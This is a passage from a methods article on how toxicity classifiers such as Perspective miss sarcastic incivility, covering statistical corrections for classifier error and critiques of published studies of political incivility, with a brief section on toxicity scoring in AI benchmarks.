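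Researchers can use these standard errors to plan how many ratings to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points between A and B, they would need roughly 540 ratings per source with this classifier and 1,000 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package, *pppower*, for such calculations.

### When some texts are more likely to be rated

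Researchers often rate a larger share of high-scoring texts than of low-scoring ones. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows for this. It gives every text a corrected label:

corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ probability of being rated

Unrated texts keep their predicted label. In the earlier sampling example, people rated 100 of 200 flagged speeches and 400 of 9,800 unflagged ones. If the prediction is the classifier's label, each of the 16 misses the raters found gets a corrected label of 24.5, because it represents 24.5 speeches. Each of the 20 false alarms gets 1 − 1 ÷ 0.5, or −1, where 0.5 is the share of flagged speeches that people rated. The other 180 flagged speeches keep a label of 1. The sum is 392 − 20 + 180, or 552 uncivil speeches,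 the same total as before. The corrected labels give correct averages and can serve as the outcome in a regression, although a label of 24.5 makes no sense for a single speech.

The prediction can also come from a model that learns from the ratings and uses other information, such as the topic or the speaker's party. To avoid biasing the estimate, the method divides the texts into groups and predicts the ratings in each group with a model trained on the other groups.

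Egami and colleagues tested the method on a toxicity dataset of 500 texts, which an older language model labeled correctly only 56.6% of the time. The share of toxic texts estimated from the model's labels alone was off by 34.8 percentage points. With 100 human ratings, the correction removed essentially all of that bias. But its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the ratings alone, so adding the model's labels barely improved the estimate. On a misinformation dataset, where the model was right 77.6% of the time, the typical error fell from 5.0 points to 4.3.

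### What the corrections assume

Every text, including the lowest-scoring ones, must have a known chance of being rated, and that chance can't be zero.

The texts being corrected must also come from the same corpus as the ratings. Researchers who track incivility over time are often tempted to rate one period and apply the correction to later ones. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show how much this depends on what stays the same. Say that B's flagged share rises from 10.6% one year to 15% the next, and the researcher has ratings only from the first year:

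| What is assumed about the second year | Uncivil share in the second year |
|---|---|
| Recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same | 30.2% |
| Flagged texts are as likely to be uncivil as before, and so are unflagged ones | 23.2% |
| B uses more insults and less sarcasm, but no more incivility | 20.0% |

In the last case, open attacks have risen from 50% to about 81% of B's incivility. The classifier flags more texts because B's attacks have become easier to detect. Researchers would need new ratings to discover this, because they can't tell from the scores alone.

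Wu and Resnick faced the same difficulty when they used Perspective to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022. Crowd workers had labeled about 1,150 comments per platform, all from August 2021. Toward the end of 2022, Twitter looked less toxic than Reddit if they assumed that Perspective's error rates had stayed the same, but more toxic if they assumed that each score still corresponded to the same probability of toxicity. The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did.

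Perspective changed in May 2022 and began giving many comments much lower scores. Anyone who averaged the raw scores would have seen a sudden drop in toxicity on all three platforms.

Any mistakes in the human ratings also carry over into the corrected estimate. If raters who see texts without context miss 40% of the sarcastic attacks, the corrected estimate will settle at 16% for B and 20% for A, no matter how many texts they rate.

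*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes having a more careful judge review a random part of the validation sample. For sarcasm, the judge could be someone who knows the events under discussion and sees the surrounding debate. The judge must also see some texts on which the raters agreed, because if every rater missed a joke, they will all have labeled it "civil".

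They tested this on the Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues had collected, treating the labels of a held-out panel of crowd workers as correct. They estimated how personal attacks were related to whether the author was logged in. The panel's labels gave a logistic regression coefficient of −1.42. Correcting a classifier with the majority label of two raters left the estimate off by 0.33. When a quarter of the rated comments were also reviewed, the average error was about 0.01. Review corrects mistakes relative to the reviewer's standard, so it can't show whether the reviewer's idea of incivility is right.

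### Errors in regressions

Political scientists often put a classifier's labels into a regression, for example to test whether opposition members are less civil or whether incivility attracts attention. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that the classifier's errors can bias the results in any direction if the regression has several explanatory variables, is not a simple linear one, or the errors are uneven. Many assume that measurement error can only make a relationship look weaker, but that holds for a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable and random errors.

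Missed sarcasm can hide a strong relationship between incivility and sharing. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts by B, civil posts and open attacks average 10 shares each, and sarcastic attacks average 30.

| Type of post | Posts | Average shares | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 800 | 10 | 16 | 784 |
| Open attack | 100 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Sarcastic attack | 100 | 30 | 10 | 90 |

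Uncivil posts actually average 20 shares and civil posts 10. But the posts the classifier flags average 11.9 shares and the rest average 12.0, because it misses most of the popular sarcastic attacks. A researcher who trusted the classifier would conclude that incivility has no effect on sharing.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues demonstrate the problem with Perspective and 448,000 news-site comments that people had also labeled. Perspective did well by the usual measures, with 92% accuracy and an F1 of 0.79. However, it wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The researchers ran two regressions with Perspective's labels and again with the human ones:

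- When they used likes and identity disclosure to explain toxicity, Perspective's labels showed a small negative relationship between likes and toxicity. The human labels showed none.
- When they used likes and toxicity to explain identity disclosure, Perspective's labels hid a direct relationship between likes and disclosure that appeared with the human labels.

The same classifier therefore produced a false finding in one analysis and hid a real one in the other. Its errors here were mainly false alarms about identity, but missed sarcasm could also create or hide findings when it is related to a variable in the regression, such as party or being in opposition.

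TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a correction that fits the regression of interest together with an error model, which describes how the classifier's label depends on the human label and the other variables. For each text without a human label, it considers both possible labels and weights them by how likely they are. With 10,000 human labels, the correction worked on the Perspective example. It can also handle incivility as an explanatory variable, whereas Egami and colleagues designed their method for outcomes. The main risk is leaving a relevant variable out of the error model. For example, if the classifier misses more sarcasm from the opposition, the model has to include opposition status.

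In a review of 48 studies that used trained text classifiers, published from 2013 to 2021, 85% reported a measure of accuracy but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors. Correction can matter even when accuracy is high. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Errors in language-model labels

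Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts, then tested 2,361 hypotheses. Judged against results from human labels, the conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models they tested and for half with small ones. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one.

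Newer models would probably do better, but Baumann and colleagues found that accuracy explained only a small part of the risk. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the threshold for statistical significance.

A researcher can also get almost any result by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68.3% of those where there was a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the most interesting result could report a false finding without meaning to cheat. Settling on a prompt before looking at the main result guards against this.

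Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone produced false findings about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections brought false findings down to the expected rate but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because uncorrected labels make estimates look more precise than they are.

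Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) are more encouraging about corrections in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They tested prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning on four datasets, using labels from four models. On average, both methods gave more accurate estimates than the same human ratings alone. The design-based method usually did better, but on one dataset it did worse than the ratings alone, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 ratings. Egami and colleagues managed with 100, but they estimated a single share, while this study estimated five quantities in each regression.

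Changing models partway through a project is particularly risky. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that models err in different directions, so a switch can reverse a conclusion even if the analysis stays the same. Researchers with a long series of Perspective scores will soon have to switch. If the new model's recall for B is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate is 0.10, B's flagged share will jump from 10.6% to 26% with no change in B's behavior. Rating random samples from before and after the switch solves this problem because each period gets its own correction, which raises the Perspective estimate by 9.4 points and lowers the new model's by 6.

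### A reporting checklist

Readers need enough information to judge both the classifier's errors and the correction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend publishing corrected and uncorrected results side by side, Fiedler asks for error rates with confidence intervals for everything being compared, and Baumann and colleagues want researchers to disclose every model and prompt they tried. The table adds the other details a study of sarcasm needs to report and fills them in for source B, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

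| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of incivility, and whether it covers sarcasm | Disrespect toward a person or group, including sarcasm |
| Classifier, version, threshold or prompt, and dates of use | One dated model version, with the full prompt, used over a single week |
| Other classifiers, prompts and thresholds tried | Three prompts, compared on 200 separate texts, with all results in an appendix |
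| Text and context given to the classifier and to the raters | Both received the whole text and the previous remark |
| How texts entered the validation sample | 500 texts, each with the same known chance of selection |
| Who the raters were and how well they agreed | Five per text, balanced by party, with agreement reported for each party |
| Recall for this source | 0.45 [0.36, 0.55] |
| Recall by type of incivility | Open attacks 0.80 [0.67, 0.89]; sarcasm 0.10 [0.04, 0.21] |
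| False-alarm rate for this source | 0.02 [0.01, 0.04] |
| Uncorrected estimate | 10.6% |
| Estimate from ratings alone | 20.0% [16.5, 23.5] |
| Corrected estimate and method | 20.0% [17.0, 23.0], using the average difference in B's own sample |
| Comparison with source A | A minus B: 7.0 points uncorrected, 0.0 corrected [−3.6, 3.6] |
| Material for checking the result | Individual ratings, classifier labels and selection probabilities |

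## Judging published findings that rest on toxicity scores

Published studies of political incivility rarely report recall for sarcasm. A reader can still judge a finding by working out how much sarcasm the classifier would have had to miss, and where, to produce that result. Sometimes the amount is implausibly large, but for one recent finding, missed sarcasm in about 3,000 people's comments would be enough.

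### The rise in Congress

*Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective to score 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress posted between 2009 and 2019. The average score rose from 11.8 to 14.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, an increase of 23%. Scores also rose within individual politicians' feeds, so the arrival of ruder members can't explain the whole increase.

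The scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings (0.65 for Democratic raters, 0.58 for Republican ones). That is higher than the 0.51 for news passages and the maximum of 0.44 that Alvarez and Morrier found for Canadian debates. Gervais, Dye and Chin's poor F1 on congressional tweets doesn't contradict the reported rise, because scores too inaccurate to label single tweets can still track an average if the errors stay the same from year to year. Three other language tools, which looked for hate speech, uncivil words and swear words, generally confirmed the rise. They probably miss the same sarcasm as Perspective, so their agreement adds little evidence about sarcastic incivility.

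Missed sarcasm could have created the apparent rise if members replaced sarcastic attacks with open ones. If open attacks score 45, like the uncivil examples that Frimer and colleagues print, and everything else, including sarcasm, scores 10, then open attacks must have grown from about 5% to 13% of tweets. For total incivility to have stayed level, sarcastic attacks would have had to fall by 8 percentage points. Motte (2025), in *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*, used a language model to label House members' tweets from 2019 and 2020 and found sarcasm, irony or humor of any kind in only 5.8%. The share in 2009 would have had to be nearly 14%, with hostile sarcasm making up the whole difference, which seems unlikely. If sarcasm grew along with insults, the scores understate the rise in incivility.

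The 23% describes the average score and needs to be read with care, because the number of open attacks in the example more than doubles.

Changes in subject matter threaten the finding more than sarcasm does. Words such as "president", "Republicans" and "shooting" can raise scores in civil sentences, and Frimer and colleagues found that tweets to or about Donald Trump accounted for part of the rise. The rise was steepest among liberal Democrats, whose party lost the presidency in 2017. Because the data end in 2019, they can't show whether the rise was a lasting change or a reaction to one president.

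Frimer and colleagues found no rise in incivility in congressional floor speeches or presidential debates, and they took this as a sign that social media encourages incivility. That inference is less well supported than the trend they found on Twitter, because hostility on the floor is more likely to be indirect, and toxicity scores could stay flat there even if incivility increased.

### Comparing years and languages

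Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without announcing it, which makes scores from different years harder to compare. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* rescored about 100,000 short texts in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%), and the average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

Retraining can create a false trend when researchers score each year's texts as they appear. A proportional drop of that size would have turned the 14.5 for Congress in 2019 into about 9.5, well below the figure for 2009. Scoring all the texts at once avoids this problem. Frimer and colleagues sent Perspective one text per second, so scoring 1.3 million tweets would have taken about 15 days. Unless they stopped for long periods, retraining is unlikely to have caused their trend.

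Even a single version of the model may be less accurate for some years than for others. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had reason to update Perspective as slurs and coded language changed. A model that stays the same will probably miss insults coined after its training data ended, which would make recent years look more civil than they were. Texts can also change in other ways, such as length. Twitter doubled its character limit in November 2017, giving each tweet more room for rude language.

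Differences in how Perspective scores each language can also distort comparisons between them. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that Perspective scored German text well above text in other languages. On average, moderators relying on the scores would act against four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translations of the same material. A study that compares raw scores could therefore rank German politicians as ruder than British ones when both had said the same things.

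Subtracting each country's average removes a constant difference between countries, but not differences between languages within a country. A Swiss party whose members mostly tweet in German would still look more toxic than one whose members tweet in French.

### A trend that depends on the measure

In *Elite Political Discourse has Become More Toxic in Western Countries*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) studied nearly 18 million tweets by parliamentarians in 17 countries over five years. In the March 2025 version, they measured incivility with Perspective, adjusted for differences between countries, and found that average toxicity nearly doubled. In the main text, they justified using Perspective on the grounds that it is widely used, and described validation against human coding only for the topic labels.

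Their current version covers 26 countries from 2017 to 2022 and uses GPT-4.1 as its main instrument. The model scored each tweet on a four-level rubric:

| Score | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Civil | Policy criticism, announcements, praise |
| 1 | Mildly uncivil | Sarcasm, mockery or condescension without a direct attack |
| 2 | Very uncivil | Insults; accusations of lying, corruption or incompetence |
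| 3 | Extremely uncivil | Threats, dehumanization, calls for violence |

The main analysis counts only scores of 2 and 3, which Törnberg and Chueri call severe incivility. Severe incivility rose from about 2.7% of tweets in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021 and 2022, so the rise still appeared after the measure changed. But a sarcastic remark such as "Congratulations to the minister on a triumph of planning" would normally score 1, so the main analysis excludes it even when GPT-4.1 interprets it correctly.

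Four coders checked 1,195 tweets, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as two of the coders agreed with each other. For severe incivility, its precision was 0.84 and its recall was 0.65. These figures don't describe the whole corpus, because the sample was chosen to include many borderline tweets.

If politicians had only replaced sarcasm with insults, severe incivility would have risen while the share of tweets scoring 1 or more stayed flat. But that share also rose, from 17.9% to 23.5%. For missed sarcasm to explain the whole rise, at least 5.6% of all tweets in 2017 would have to be attacks that GPT-4.1 scored 0, or about one in fifteen of the tweets it scored as civil. That minimum assumes it missed none in 2021. GPT-4.1 probably did miss some sarcasm, since it wasn't given the politician's name, party or country and was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure, but such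 a large drop in missed sarcasm is hard to believe.

More seriously, the trend disappeared when Törnberg and Chueri ran their new analysis with Perspective's scores. In the table, odds ratios above 1 mean more incivility and those below 1 mean less. An asterisk marks a result compatible with no difference.

| Measure | Later in the period | Party in government | More populist party | More democratic country |
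|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, severe incivility | 1.15 | 0.62 | 1.46 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1, any incivility | 1.06 | 0.49 | 1.25 | 1.01* |
| Open classifier, severe incivility | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 0.89* |
| Perspective, average score | 1.00* | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.04* |

Törnberg and Chueri first trained the open classifier on GPT-4.1's labels, so it isn't an independent check on GPT-4.1. The comparison is therefore between GPT-4.1 and Perspective, which show different trends.

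Törnberg and Chueri blame the flat line on Perspective's retraining and its weakness in languages such as Finnish, Latvian and Turkish. Retraining can explain the flat line only if Perspective scored the tweets at different times, and in that case it could equally have produced the steep rise in the 2025 version. Poor language coverage is a better explanation because the new version added countries, but it would be more convincing if the original 17 countries still showed a rise.

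The two instruments may also have measured different things. GPT-4.1's category of severe incivility includes accusations such as "they are destroying the country", which contain no rude words and may score low on Perspective. If politicians made more accusations but not more insults, both results could be right. Counting accusations and insults separately among the tweets that scored 2 would test this.

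The findings about parties are more secure. All four measures show less incivility from governing parties than from the opposition, and the gap in GPT-4.1's ratings is wider when mild mockery is counted. This finding would be overturned only if the measures missed far more sarcasm from governing parties than from the opposition, and the table suggests the reverse. Populist parties are also less civil on every measure, although the difference shrinks when mild incivility is counted.

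Törnberg and Chueri claim slightly too much when they call their estimates for populist and radical-right parties lower bounds. In the validation sample, GPT-4.1 missed severe incivility in 13.5% of radical-right tweets and wrongly reported it in 6.4%, a net undercount of 7.1 points. The net undercount was 6.9 points for social democrats and 10.2 for liberals, so GPT-4.1 doesn't seem to have understated the radical right's incivility more than its rivals'.

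The 2025 version also found the most toxicity in posts about identity, crime, migration and nationalism. Some of that pattern may come from ordinary words that raise Perspective's scores, such as "Muslim" and "killed", so false alarms are a greater concern here than missed sarcasm.

### Whether incivility wins attention and votes

Frimer and colleagues estimated that an extremely uncivil tweet (a score of 100) got ten times as many retweets as an extremely civil one (a score of 0). Congressional tweets averaged about 13, with a typical spread of 10, so the estimate extends a trend far beyond almost all the data.

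Motte made a more careful comparison in a preliminary draft about members of Congress from 2017 to 2022, matching tweets by the same politician in the same week and adjusting for topic, criticism, emotion and sarcasm. Tweets scoring above 0.26 on Perspective got 16.8% more likes than the others. Motte chose that threshold because it best matched one person's toxicity labels for 300 tweets, but even at that threshold F1 was only about 0.4, judging by the published graph.

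As a check, Motte had the language model DeepSeek-v3 label tweets using a definition of political incivility, and the estimated advantage fell to about 5%. DeepSeek's labels matched human ones well, with an average F1 of 0.87 across toxic and non-toxic tweets, but that test used only tweets on which two annotators had agreed, which probably removed some of the ambiguous sarcasm.

Both measures support the claim that openly uncivil tweets attract likes, but one estimate is three times the other. Neither measure treats ordinary sarcasm as incivility, because DeepSeek was told to count only "extreme sarcasm" as toxic. But Motte labeled sarcasm separately and adjusted for it, so popular sarcastic tweets in the comparison group don't hide the effect of insults. The broader claim that incivility attracts likes would fail only if sarcastic attacks were much less popular than civil tweets. Motte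 found that sarcasm, irony and humor generally increased likes, though much less among strongly critical tweets.

The finding about votes is weaker. Motte found the days when a House member's average Perspective score was in that member's top 1%, then compared survey answers from the week before and the week after. Support for the member rose by 2.4 percentage points. When Motte used DeepSeek's labels to find the days, the increase was 0.9 points (p = 0.072), which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

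Motte attributes the smaller effect to the loss of detail in yes-or-no labels. That may be right, but Perspective may also have picked out days when members tweeted about shootings or abortion, subjects associated with higher scores. If members had already been mocking opponents sarcastically in the week before and Perspective missed it, the comparison would show the effect of switching to open insults instead of the effect of incivility.

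Motte found no change in support after days of unusual irony, but this is weak evidence about sarcastic attacks. The irony detector gave tweets an average score of about 0.40, while DeepSeek labeled only 5.8% as containing sarcasm, irony or humor. The detector also doesn't separate attacks from harmless jokes.

### Sarcasm lost before coding

Filtering comments by toxicity score before coding them can distort comparisons between groups as well as hide sarcasm. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* used GPT-4.1 to code only comments that met a Perspective cutoff of 0.578, from people with at least three such comments. This left 62,598 of 1,854,320 comments. All of them came from the two weeks after the second presidential debate of 2024 began.

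One of the paper's examples of sarcasm, "What spice goes best with liberal tears?", shows what the filter removed. It comes from a group scoring around 0.21. The researchers checked GPT-4.1's answers against human coding of 626 comments, but all of those had already passed the filter, so this check couldn't reveal incivility that the filter had missed.

The researchers were looking for "partisan warriors", people who visit the other side's channels to attack it. Among people who commented only on conservative channels, 27.3% were warriors, meaning that they mainly attacked conservatives. The figure for liberal channels was 6.6%. However, these are percentages of the few people who passed the filter:

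| | Only on conservative channels | Only on liberal channels |
|---|---|---|
| All commenters | 187,365 | 411,893 |
| Passed the filter | 946 (0.5%) | 6,024 (1.5%) |
| Partisan warriors | 258 | 397 |
| Warriors as a share of those who passed | 27.3% | 6.6% |
| Warriors as a share of all commenters | 0.14% | 0.10% |

The fourfold difference between the channels shrinks to a factor of about 1.4 when everyone is included. If the filter dropped about 3,000 people who repeatedly mocked liberals on conservative channels, and nobody comparable on liberal ones, adding them back would lower the conservative figure to 6.6% and remove the difference. Those people would be only 1.6% of the people who commented solely on conservative channels.

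The same filter affects the paper's finding about likes. On conservative channels, toxic attacks on Kamala Harris got 2.7 times as many likes as toxic comments with no clear target. On liberal channels, attacks on Trump had no similar advantage. But the analysis included hardly any sarcasm about Trump, so liberal audiences may still like sarcastic attacks on him more. Giving GPT-4.1 a random sample of comments from below the threshold would show whether either result changes.

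### Scores for language models

Perspective's errors also affect claims about the safety of AI systems. In a common test, a language model continues the opening of a text, and Perspective scores the continuation. A model that produces polite contempt can pass. Developers have also used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, which can discard civil discussion of minorities while keeping sarcastic abuse. Hartmann and colleagues warn that using the same tool to filter the data and grade the resulting model rewards the tool's errors instead of exposing them. Retraining Perspective also makes its scores unstable. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs* reports that rescoring the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, produced 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

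### Which claims to trust

The table sorts the main claims by how well they withstand these objections. The last column gives the evidence most likely to change each judgment.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional tweets became more openly rude from 2009 to 2019 | Likely to hold | Human ratings of random tweets from each year, matched by topic |
| Opposition parties are less civil than governing parties | Likely to hold | Many missed sarcastic attacks by governing parties |
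| Populist parties are less civil than others | Likely to hold | Human ratings of low-scoring tweets from each party |
| Openly uncivil tweets by members of Congress get more likes | Likely to hold, but the size is uncertain | A repeat with a measure validated on sarcasm |
| Incivility rose among parliamentarians across Western countries | In doubt | Perspective's trend for the original 17 countries, with scoring dates |
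| Congress became less civil on Twitter but not in speeches | In doubt | Human ratings of speeches from early and late years |
| Posts on identity, crime and migration are the most toxic | In doubt | Human ratings of posts containing words that raise scores |
| Bursts of incivility win votes | In doubt | A larger survey, with attacks labeled by form |
| Partisan warriors are more common among people who comment only on conservative channels | Cannot be judged | A random sample of comments below the filter |
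| Liberal audiences don't reward attacks on Trump | Cannot be judged | Likes for sarcastic comments below the filter |
| One country's politicians are ruder than another's, based on raw Perspective scores | Cannot be judged | Ratings by native speakers using one codebook |
| A language model with low toxicity scores rarely expresses contempt | Cannot be judged | Human ratings of its low-scoring outputs |
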